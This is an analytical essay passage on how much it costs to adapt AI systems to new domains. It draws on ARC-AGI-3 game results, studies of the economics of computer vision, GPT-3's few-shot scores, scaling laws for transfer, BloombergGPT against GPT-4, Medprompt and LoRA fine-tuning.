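When the test came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the AI models, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation's conclusion was very close to the bottleneck claim. It argued that reasoning models could automate a domain only if their training covered the relevant knowledge and something could check their answers exactly. Because gathering the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, the foundation argued that automation would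 spread wherever investors expected a return, and that the models would remain "bottlenecked by human intelligence".

Six months later the games were nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model's largest version, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened.

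AlphaZero had to play a game millions of times to play it well, and MuZero needed a similar amount of practice to learn its model of a game's rules. GPT-6 Astra worked out a new game's rules in fewer moves than a person. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. When researchers let it write code, it also built tools as it needed them. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one for the guards' patrols.

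### How much depends on the setup

The highest scores may partly reflect the software around the model, which developers call a *harness*. It shows the model each picture of the game, sends the model's move back to the game, and determines how much the model can remember. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way and requires the model to choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the provider adapter, lets a model use its developer's own memory features.

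| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" put Claude Fable 5.2's standard score at 79% in November, and Faisal put it at 81.2% in December. ARC Prize's table lists the model at 97.7% without naming the harness, but its figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

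OpenAI had found the cause of the gap in July, when its staff read GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games. The harness that ARC Prize then used discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products already used, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

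According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish both scores. It defends the standard harness by arguing that a general AI should be able to cope with it, since all the information needed to win is there. That is a reasonable demand, but people take the test under different conditions, because they can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down.

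The adapter score is more informative about adaptation cost than the other score because the adapter contains nothing specific to any one game. OpenAI built its memory features once, for all its customers, and they helped across the whole test, so their cost is part of *F*, the cost of the shared base. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores therefore does not represent work that someone would have to repeat for every new game.

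Other harnesses contain more human help. The foundation hired researchers to build some around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but the model stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither game was among the three, so the result is mixed evidence for the foundation's conclusion that such engineering does not carry over to unseen games.

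Some of this help later becomes unnecessary. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. This score is not comparable with GPT-6's result, because the public games are easier than the secret ones and anyone can study them. But GPT-6 Astra then built similar models of the rules without a harness that prompted it to. The foundation had predicted this in March because step-by-step reasoning had also started as a prompting technique and later became part of the models. Labour that goes into *c* for one generation of models can become part of *F* for the next.

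### Practice on similar games

A system's score on secret games could still depend heavily on practice with similar ones. The foundation tries to rule this out by giving its secret games different mechanics from the public ones. But it cannot stop a developer from building thousands of its own games with coloured grids and no instructions, and nobody can tell from a final score whether a developer did this. If GPT-6 Astra had such practice, it would resemble the Adaptive Agent, which learns quickly within the kind of world its builders prepared it for.

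Being good at one set of unfamiliar-looking puzzles evidently did not make two recent models good at another, which gives some reason to doubt this kind of skill in general. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles when it scored 7.78% on the games. Part of that difference came from the harness, though even with OpenAI's settings it scored only 38.3% on the easier public set. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

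Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game that came out after the model's training data ended. That data presumably included material about the first Slay the Spire, so the game was not wholly new to the model. Still, nobody had to train a separate network for the game, whereas DeepMind trained one for every game that AlphaZero learned.

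In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust its ability to build such models of a world would be. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work. ARC Prize does not call the result general AI either. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

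### What a new game costs

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 in computing. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of 55 secret games, so each game cost about $342. With the standard harness, the model's best score cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% on the standard harness and the cost rose to $49,791, probably because it made many more moves.

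ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished. If everyone finished, a solved game would cost $17.78. If only two in ten did, the minimum for a game to be included, it would cost about $69. GPT-6 Astra therefore cost 5 to 19 times as much as people, though it did better than most of them. By Li and colleagues' rule, a firm that needed these games solved should still have been hiring people in September 2026, even though the AI's builders did not have to adapt it. This supports the claim about use but not the claim about capability.

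Small systems can be much cheaper to run, but people have to do more work first. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $18, about as much as paying one person to solve one game. The system used a freely available language model and did not train on the test games. It tested hypotheses a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. To fit the model onto the card, Frieder had to remove parts of it, store many of its weights at very low precision, retrain it to recover lost performance and modify the software that ran it. One of the chosen entries also used weights from further reinforcement learning. Frieder concluded that no single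 component explained the result.

Adding hand-crafted tools does not always improve a system. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's mid-year award for a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem, and the team found that such tools made the model worse. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

Games have two advantages over most jobs, whichever system is playing. The rules determine whether the player has won, so nobody needs to hire an expert to judge the answer, and failed attempts don't harm anyone.

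## Computer vision: when a new task is not worth the cost

For visual inspection, someone who knows the job has to label whether the part in a photograph is cracked, and if the system misses a crack, a faulty part goes to a customer. Economists have also studied the cost of computer vision more closely than that of most other kinds of AI, so it is a good test of the claim that the cost of moving AI to new domains limits its use.

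### Reusing an image model

An image model processes a photograph in layers. The first few respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last converts these responses into a score for each category. Edges and textures occur in every photograph, so builders seldom train a model from scratch. They start with one already trained on a large public collection, often ImageNet, which according to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* contains more than 14 million labelled images in over 20,000 categories. To make such a model recognise spoiled food, an engineer replaces the last layer with one that has two outputs, fresh and spoiled, and continues training on labelled photographs of ingredients.

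*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested how much pretraining helps a model find everyday objects in photographs. With about 118,000 training images, a model that started from random weights matched a pretrained one after longer training. The same was true with a tenth of the images. With only 1,000, the pretrained model scored more than twice as high. Pretraining therefore shortened training when images were plentiful, but substantially improved accuracy only when they were scarce, as they were for the manufacturers Ng met who had 50 images or fewer.

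Pretraining on ImageNet helps less with medical images. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained models to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and several conditions in chest X-rays. With more than 200,000 images for each task, pretraining barely improved the results, and small networks with random starting weights did about as well as large pretrained ones. When the team cut the retinal set to 5,000 images, pretraining raised a large model's score by only about two points and did almost nothing for the small ones. A typical ImageNet photograph shows one large object, such as a dog, while an early sign of diabetic eye disease can be a red dot a few pixels wide, so training on ImageNet is not much help in finding it.

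### Five years of costs

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated what a firm would pay for a vision system that does one task as well as its workers. They assumed the firm starts with a pretrained model, so nearly all the cost they count comes from adapting the model and keeping it working.

Engineering is the first expense. Using figures from one IBM project, the study assumes that building a system costs $1,765,000, which covers six months' work by six IBM engineers and four of the client's, with occasional help from a subject specialist. Upkeep then takes about 30% of the client engineers' time, or $242,840 a year. These figures are a weak point in the study because the IBM project was for forecasting demand and did not involve images, and IBM's rates account for over 80% of the building cost.

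The firm also needs labelled images. The researchers asked people familiar with each task whether images already existed and how hard it would be to get more. They used the answers to estimate prices, which ranged from nothing to about $21 per image. If a doctor earns $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to label an X-ray, the label alone costs about $17.

Conditions then drift. A supplier changes its packaging or a factory moves its lights, and the system starts making more mistakes. The estimate allows for retraining every year, with as much data as the first time. Over five years, a set of images that costs $100,000 at the start therefore leads to a total data bill of about $555,000. (This and the other five-year totals discount future spending by 5% a year, as the study does.)

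Running the system costs very little by comparison. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a rented graphics processor costs $0.34 an hour and, generously, that the system needs as many processor hours as workers would have spent on the task.

The paper's example is a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled takes up about 6% of the job, so a system that did all the checking would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year. Over five years that is worth about $65,000. The processor would cost only $240 a year, but the engineering alone would come to $2.87 million.

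Svanberg and colleagues also consider a "bare-bones" project, in which data and computing are free and two engineers work part-time. It still costs about $723,000 over five years, eleven times what the bakery would save. Including the bakers' benefits, as the full study does, would increase the saving by about 45%, but the project would still cost more than it saved. The bakery might not even save the $14,400, because the checking takes less than a third of one person's job and is spread over five people.

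A bigger bakery could spread the same cost over more bakers. A system's *minimum viable scale*, a concept Svanberg and colleagues take from Borge (2022), is the smallest size at which the system costs no more than the labour it replaces. Each baker's checking is worth about $13,100 over five years, which gives the following results for the bakery.

| | Full project | Bare-bones project |
|---|---|---|
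| Building the system | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Five years of upkeep | $1,104,000 | $558,000 |
| Total before data and computing | $2,869,000 | $723,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | 220 | 56 |

### Why the last few errors cost the most

The number of images the system needs depends on how many mistakes the firm will accept. Svanberg and colleagues asked people what error rate would get a worker taken off the task, and the answers implied that a worker has to be right about 92% of the time on average. They then converted accuracy into a number of images using a formula from Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. In the formula, the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of images raised to the power 0.12, so halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images (2^(1/0.12)).

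Suppose a system reaches 92% accuracy with 1,000 images at ten cents each, or $100 in total. Reaching 96% would take about 320,000 images ($32,000), and reaching 98% would take about 100 million ($10 million). A firm that could easily afford the 92% system might have no use for it and might never be able to afford the 98% system.

Jobs made up of many small checks are harder still. Li and colleagues break a truck driver's vehicle inspection into about 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is enough oil. If the errors are independent, a system has to answer each question correctly 99.6% of the time to get the whole inspection right 92% of the time.

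The cost estimates are least certain at high accuracy, where the curve is steepest. The experiments behind the formula stopped at 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the tasks need more than that, so the costs of those tasks are extrapolated. Later experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a single exponent doesn't fit every task. When a model only had to choose between two categories, extra images made almost no difference, and a larger model or longer training helped more. A firm could not use either study to budget for a particular system at 99% accuracy.

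### How much work is worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues applied this calculation to 414 visual tasks in the US economy, such as checking trays for missing items. They left out driving and flying, which need much more than a vision system. The 414 tasks account for 1.6% of worker pay at non-farm businesses. If each firm had to build its own systems, the tasks worth automating would account for only 23% of that share, or 0.4% of all non-farm business pay.

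Firm size explains most of this. The median employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no visual tasks would be worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. According to Brookings, even a firm with more than a million workers would be too small to automate the last 15% profitably. The 23% figure combines firms of every size, weighted by what they pay for visual work.

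Svanberg and colleagues then changed their assumptions to see how far the 23% would move.

| Assumption | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own systems | 23% |
| The system's work is worth twice a person's | 30% |
| One major cost, such as engineering, is much lower | 33% at most |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the rest | 49% |
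| One system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

Sharing a system among firms helps far more than cheaper engineering does. In the bakery example, 44 bakeries of the same size could split the $2.87 million and break even. Some shared services already exist, including one that classifies diamonds. But a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans, even though the Department of Labor's database lists the two as one task. Firms may also refuse to share their images, and persuading thousands of them to buy the same service takes a large sales force. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected falling costs to matter more than sharing.

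Costs would have to fall a long way for half of the visual work to be worth automating. If the whole cost of a system halved every year, that would happen by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, it would still not have happened by 2042. Cheaper computing alone can't produce such a fall, because computing is a small part of the total cost. Brookings points out that whichever cost falls most slowly becomes the bottleneck.

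### The 2026 estimates

The 2024 study assumed that a system either replaces people at a task or is useless. Li and colleagues allow for a system that does part of the work, such as one that sorts normal scans from abnormal ones and leaves the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

The estimate of how much time this saves is based on how much uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a worker must place an object in one of 16 equally likely categories. That takes four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If a system narrows the choice to four categories, only two questions remain, and the worker saves half the time. This assumes that every question takes equally long. Laboratory studies of reaction times support that assumption, but pressing a button in a laboratory is very different from reading a difficult scan.

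Their experiments show how quickly the returns diminish. For a choice between two categories, a small system could automate 80% of the visual work. A larger one, trained on four times as many images with 100 times the computing, could automate 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the share from 35% to 75%. Paying for the larger system makes more sense for the harder task, where people would otherwise do most of the work.

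If firms in the same industry shared systems, vision AI could profitably take over about 24% of an airport security screener's working time, nearly all of it through full automation. For zoologists the figure is about 6%, all of it through partial automation, because identifying animals can involve more than 250 categories.

Li and colleagues' figure of about 11% for firms that build their own systems combines 8.4 points from partial automation with 2.4 from full automation. It is lower than the 23% in the 2024 study, but the difference doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive, because the newer study counts only the visual part of each task and sets the required accuracy at a worker's typical level, not the lowest an employer would tolerate. The figure rises to 96.7% with sharing across an industry and to 99.6% with sharing across the economy.

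Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, project that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use vision AI by 2035. The earlier 23% figure was a share of pay, so the match is a coincidence. They attribute about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people to scale, meaning whether a firm does enough of a task to justify the fixed cost.

This looks hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues, who calculate that more than 99.99% of firms would currently automate nothing on their own. The results differ partly because of the date and partly because of the method. Lashkari and colleagues fitted their model to the number of firms that used vision AI in 2023, and their projection relies on falling computing prices. If engineers' time remains the main expense, adoption could be slower than they project.

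The long-run figures are less settled. A March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale* attributed about three-quarters of the variation to scale and projected that vision AI would raise output by about 7% by 2075. An abstract on OxTalks for another version put the increase at 18%. Scale plays a large role in both drafts that report it, but the effect on output depends heavily on the details of the model.

### Models that can already see and read

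General models could remove much of this fixed cost. When the 2024 study came out, TIME noted that tuning a vision system to tell medicine bottles apart takes a large set of labelled pictures, while OpenAI had got GPT-4 to moderate online content with a detailed policy document and a few labelled examples. If a model that understands both text and images could inspect ingredients from written instructions, the bakery would not need to train a vision system.

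Neil Thompson, who led the study, accepted that language models might be easier to customise, but replied that costs would remain restrictive "so long as a small engineering team is needed" to fit the system into a company's work. The bare-bones estimate partly supports him. Even with free data and computing, the cost of the small team makes about half of the visual work too expensive to automate. But removing the other costs would more than double the share worth automating, from 23% to 49%.

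His reply also depends on the team. The bakery could afford a system that cost less than $1,200 a month, including the camera and setup time. A general model that a baker could instruct through a phone might cost that little, but a project that takes two engineers six months will not.

Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons to expect specialised models to survive. The first was that progress in general models might slow down. It has not slowed on ARC-AGI-3, although that benchmark's coloured grids are much simpler than photographs. The second reason, which has held up better, was that some tasks need data that outside developers are unlikely to have. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The manufacturer could now include its catalogue in a general model's input instead of training a model on it, but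 someone would still have to photograph the parts and check that the model could tell similar ones apart.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many visual tasks still need tuning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training the AIs' Eyes*, Joseph Nelson, who runs the computer-vision company Roboflow, says the best general models are still unreliable at precise measurement and at locating objects. He thinks fine-tuning can solve most problems for customers willing to pay for it, and compares vision now to language when GPT-4 came out. Roboflow makes its money from people who build vision systems, so Nelson has a reason to stress the need for them. Still, a factory has to measure and locate things to decide whether a scratch is too long.

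*Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested general models, without tuning them first, on 50 difficult cases in medical imaging. OpenAI's GPT-5 diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. All the models tested have since had several successors, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. The test also didn't measure how much tuning would have helped.

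### What a high price says about ability

A vision system that is not worth buying for one bakery becomes worth buying when 44 bakeries share it, even though its abilities have not changed. The jump from 23% to 88% in the 2024 study also comes from sharing, so these percentages measure how work is divided among firms at least as much as they measure what AI can do. They are strong evidence for the claim about use, but they cannot establish the claim about capability by themselves.

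Some of the cost does reflect a limit on the models' ability. A new baker can learn to recognise spoiled flour from a few examples, while a fine-tuned model may need thousands. By Chollet's measure, that makes the model less intelligent, however accurate it becomes. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has made a similar argument using a biologist's job of identifying one type of cell on slides. But this limit mainly affects the cost of data, and in the bakery example the engineering alone was too expensive.

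Brookings gives a reason to think the two claims are closer than this: accuracy improves predictably with more data and computing, so almost any level of performance is available at some price, and progress in AI amounts to lowering that price. That is reasonable for a task with fixed categories and a supply of labelled pictures. But it doesn't cover the earlier work of noticing that the bakery has a problem with its flour, deciding what counts as spoiled and working out where to put the camera. In all of these estimates, people do that work, and the firm pays for it again with each new task.

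## Language models: few-shot adaptation and the contest with specialised models

The bakery's image model could learn its task only from labelled photographs because it couldn't take in an explanation. In a language task, the instructions and the work are both text, so a model that can continue any text can also continue one that begins with instructions. In 2020, OpenAI used its language model GPT-3 to test how far this could replace training for each task.

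### How GPT-3 did new tasks

GPT-3 learned to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. To give it a task, a user wrote out some solved examples and left the last one unfinished. LAMBADA, one of OpenAI's tests, asks for the missing last word of a passage. An invented prompt in the same style looks like this:

```
The baker put a loaf in the oven. Later he took out the ____. → loaf
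Maria left her umbrella on the bus. When it rained, she missed her ____. → umbrella
Tom brushed the horse and saddled it. Then he climbed onto the ____. →
```

The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt contained only the last passage, "back of the horse" would be a good continuation, since nothing would indicate that the answer must be one word. The first two lines show that it must, so "horse" becomes the most likely answer. The examples do not change the model's weights, so the next request has to include them again.

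Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The previous record was 68.0%. The model did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. Google's BERT-Large scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test, or 256 in all. But the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0, and GPT-3 was much further behind on some other tests.

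| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (a conversation about a passage) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (eight mixed tests) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| DROP (reading that involves arithmetic) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

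GPT-3's score of 49.4 on WiC is no better than chance. It was often weak at comparing two sentences, however the researchers phrased the question. The fine-tuned scores may somewhat overstate those models' ability. A model trained on one narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns in it, such as that sentences containing "not" are usually false, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere.

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, which differed mainly in size. The larger versions made better use of the examples.

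| Parameters | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | Adding two-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 32.1 | 4.5 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 71.2 | 100.0 |

On SuperGLUE, the gap to the best fine-tuned model shrank from about 39 points for the smallest version to about 16 for the largest. These scores come from the practice questions, so the largest model's differs slightly from its official 71.8. The largest model also got 80% of three-digit additions right. Memory alone does not explain this, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the additions in their tests and found only 17. However, the model almost never managed to read a word spelled backwards, which a child can do after one example.

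These scores are now out of date. Three years later, GPT-4, given no examples, scored 76% on a set of questions about company accounts, while a model fine-tuned for those questions scored 61%.

### How much domain data pretraining replaces

If larger models need fewer examples, it should be possible to measure how many fewer. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this for models learning to predict code in Python, a programming language. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on ordinary English text first, and varied both the size of the models and the amount of Python. They then asked how much extra Python a model without pretraining would need to do as well as a pretrained model of the same size. That quantity is the *effective data transferred*, and it follows a simple formula:

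*D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β*

- *D_T* is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- *D_F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position. (Elsewhere in this account, *N* is the number of domains.)
- *k*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the experiments. For models that start with English text, *k* is 19,000, *α* is 0.18 and *β* is 0.38.

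For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, about as much text as two novels, the formula gives 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38, or about 250 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth 250 times as much Python as the model received. The table compares this case with a larger model and with more Python.

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
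|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million characters | 250 million | 250 |
| 1 billion | 1 million characters | 600 million | 600 |
| 100 million | 100 million characters | 570 million | 6 |

Making the model ten times larger increased transfer about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python, because the exponent for model size, *β*, is roughly twice the exponent for data, *α*. A model about 40% larger therefore needs only half as much domain data for the same transfer. Model size probably matters this much because larger models gain more reusable knowledge from general text. Without pretraining, extra size did not help when Python was scarce, because models of every size learned what they could from the small dataset and then stopped improving.

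The ratio in the last column falls as Python becomes plentiful, because *D_T* grows much more slowly than *D_F*. Pretraining on English helps a model with the English words in comments and variable names, for instance, but a model trained on enough Python will learn those anyway, and the rest can be learned only from Python. With the largest datasets, models with only a million parameters performed better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones could not catch up. Hernandez and colleagues called this negative transfer *ossification*, but they did not try hard to fix it and thought larger models might behave differently.

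The choice of general data matters too. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and *α* fell to 0.096. With these values, the first case in the table would give about 870 million characters instead of 250 million. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other languages to help more than they did, and concluded that training on the target domain is much better when possible.

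They also used the formula to explain why GPT-3 could learn from a prompt. For a model of its size, 300 characters of Python, a few short lines, would give 2.8 times as much effective data as almost no Python. They called this speculative, since it assumes that examples in a prompt work like fine-tuning and applies the formula to a model about a hundred times larger than any they had tested.

The law is good evidence for Ngo's prediction that successive systems would need less data in each new domain. But it comes from one pair of domains, and it measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how often it gives a correct answer. It also holds only when domain data is scarce, and does not cover training on labelled examples or by reinforcement learning. Nor does it include the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that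 does:

*error = E + (G + A ÷ p^a) ÷ f^b*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *a* and *b* are fitted exponents, and *E* is error that no amount of data removes. More pretraining shrinks the term with *A* but does not change *G*, so *G* measures what a model can learn only from domain data. Suppose *G* is 1 and the term with *A* starts at 4. Unlimited pretraining would then remove four-fifths of the avoidable error, and the builder would have to collect domain data to reduce the rest. For data, the bottleneck claim amounts to the claim that *G* is large in most domains that matter.

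### Finance: BloombergGPT against GPT-4

Finance should be a domain with a large *G*, because its language is specialised and much of its data is private. Bloomberg, which sells financial information, had been collecting such data for forty years. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used this archive to build a language model with 50 billion parameters. It combined 363 billion tokens of company filings, news and other financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on most of it. Training took about 53 days on 512 graphics processors, or roughly 650,000 processor-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, estimates the computing cost at $2.67 million. That excludes the cost of staff, unsuccessful runs and forty years of data collection.

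BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public tests of financial language, compared with 54.4 for the best of three general models that anyone could download. One task was to judge whether news was good or bad for investors. For example, news that a company is cutting 10,000 jobs sounds bad, but it may raise the company's share price.

GPT-4 came out in the same month as the BloombergGPT paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with smaller models that other teams had trained for a single test.

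| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad news for investors | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Good or bad news for a company | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Headlines about commodity prices | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| How names in company filings are related | Not tested | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Linked questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

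GPT-4 beat the finance model on four of the five tests they had in common, although OpenAI had not built it for finance. It led by about 35 points on news for investors and by 33 on questions about accounts, where a model has to combine figures from text and tables over several steps. On a related test with single questions, asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning raised its score from 69% to 78%. The fine-tuned model scored 69% and financial experts scored 91%. General reasoning, which OpenAI had developed once, helped more here than training on hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text. GPT-4's size may also have helped, since Li, Chan and colleagues believed it was the larger model.

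Small specialised models still did best wherever the answers had to follow a fixed scheme, such as labelling every name as a person, a place or an organisation. The best system on that labelling test was a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements. The same kind of model trained on general text scored only 17.2, the lowest of any system tested.

The public tests may also understate the value of Bloomberg's private archive. On Bloomberg's five internal sentiment tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best general model 35.8, a lead of 27 points compared with 8 on the public tests. BloombergGPT's training data probably included the text of the internal tests, without the answers, which would exaggerate the lead. GPT-4 was not evaluated on them, so its victory shows only that general models can win on tasks that use public financial data.

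The cost comparison favours the general model even though it was far more expensive to build. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) repeats an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. That would pay for the compute to train about 37 models like BloombergGPT. If GPT-4 needed no adaptation, it would be cheaper than training a separate model for each domain once there were 38 or more domains, and its customers use it in many more than that.

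A specialised model also goes out of date. The financial text used to train Bloomberg's model ends in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that markets change so fast that such a model may soon need costly retraining. An alternative is *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant ones into the model's input. When a company publishes new accounts, someone can add them to the collection without retraining the model. In 2020, a much smaller model that could search 21 million documents beat GPT-3 by almost 15 points on Natural Questions.

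### Medicine: Med-PaLM 2 against a careful prompt

Google built Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, published later that year, compared Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 using Medprompt, a method that left GPT-4's weights unchanged. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method as having three parts.

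1. For each new question, a program finds the most similar questions in a stock of solved ones and adds them to the input. A question about chest pain, for instance, arrives with other questions about chest pain.
2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 wrote itself, so the model reasons in the same way before it answers.
3. The program asks the question several times with the answer options in a different order, then combines the replies. This reduces the effect of any preference for, say, option A.

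According to *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), GPT-4 with Medprompt set records on all nine datasets in a standard collection of medical questions. On MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, it scored above 90% and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist method. It also needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2.

Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, so nobody has to rewrite it for law or engineering. Like OpenAI's memory settings in the ARC-AGI-3 games, it is mostly part of *F*, the cost of the shared base. But it needs a stock of solved questions. Medical exams supply thousands, while a hospital that wants to sort its own referral letters may have no such collection.

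Medical training may still be useful, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models, and a better base model can beat a worse one that has had extra training. The same goes for finance, where GPT-4 and the specialised model were built separately. To measure what specialised training adds, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. Grangier and colleagues did this with their small models and found fine-tuning essential. This is consistent with GPT-4's results. Building a new model from scratch for a domain, as Bloomberg did, has become hard to justify, but a modest amount of further training for an existing model may still be worthwhile.

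### Low-rank fine-tuning

That further training has also become much cheaper, largely through *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, whereas LoRA freezes the weights and trains a small correction that is added to them.

A language model stores most of its weights in large square or rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. In GPT-3, a typical one has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

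*new W = W + B × A*

*B* has 12,288 rows and only a few columns, and *A* has that same small number of rows and 12,288 columns. This small number is the *rank*. With a rank of 4, the two matrices contain 2 × 12,288 × 4, or about 98,000 weights, roughly 1,500 times fewer than the original. Their product still corrects all 151 million positions, but the correction is simple because every row is a mixture of the same four patterns. LoRA works because adapting a good general model to a new domain usually takes only a simple correction.

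GPT-3 has 96 layers. An engineer who corrects two matrices in each layer trains about 19 million weights instead of 175 billion. How much this saves depends on the kind of cost.

- **Memory.** Training normally stores about three extra numbers for every weight it changes, to keep track of the corrections. LoRA stores them for 19 million weights only, so the job fits on far fewer processors.
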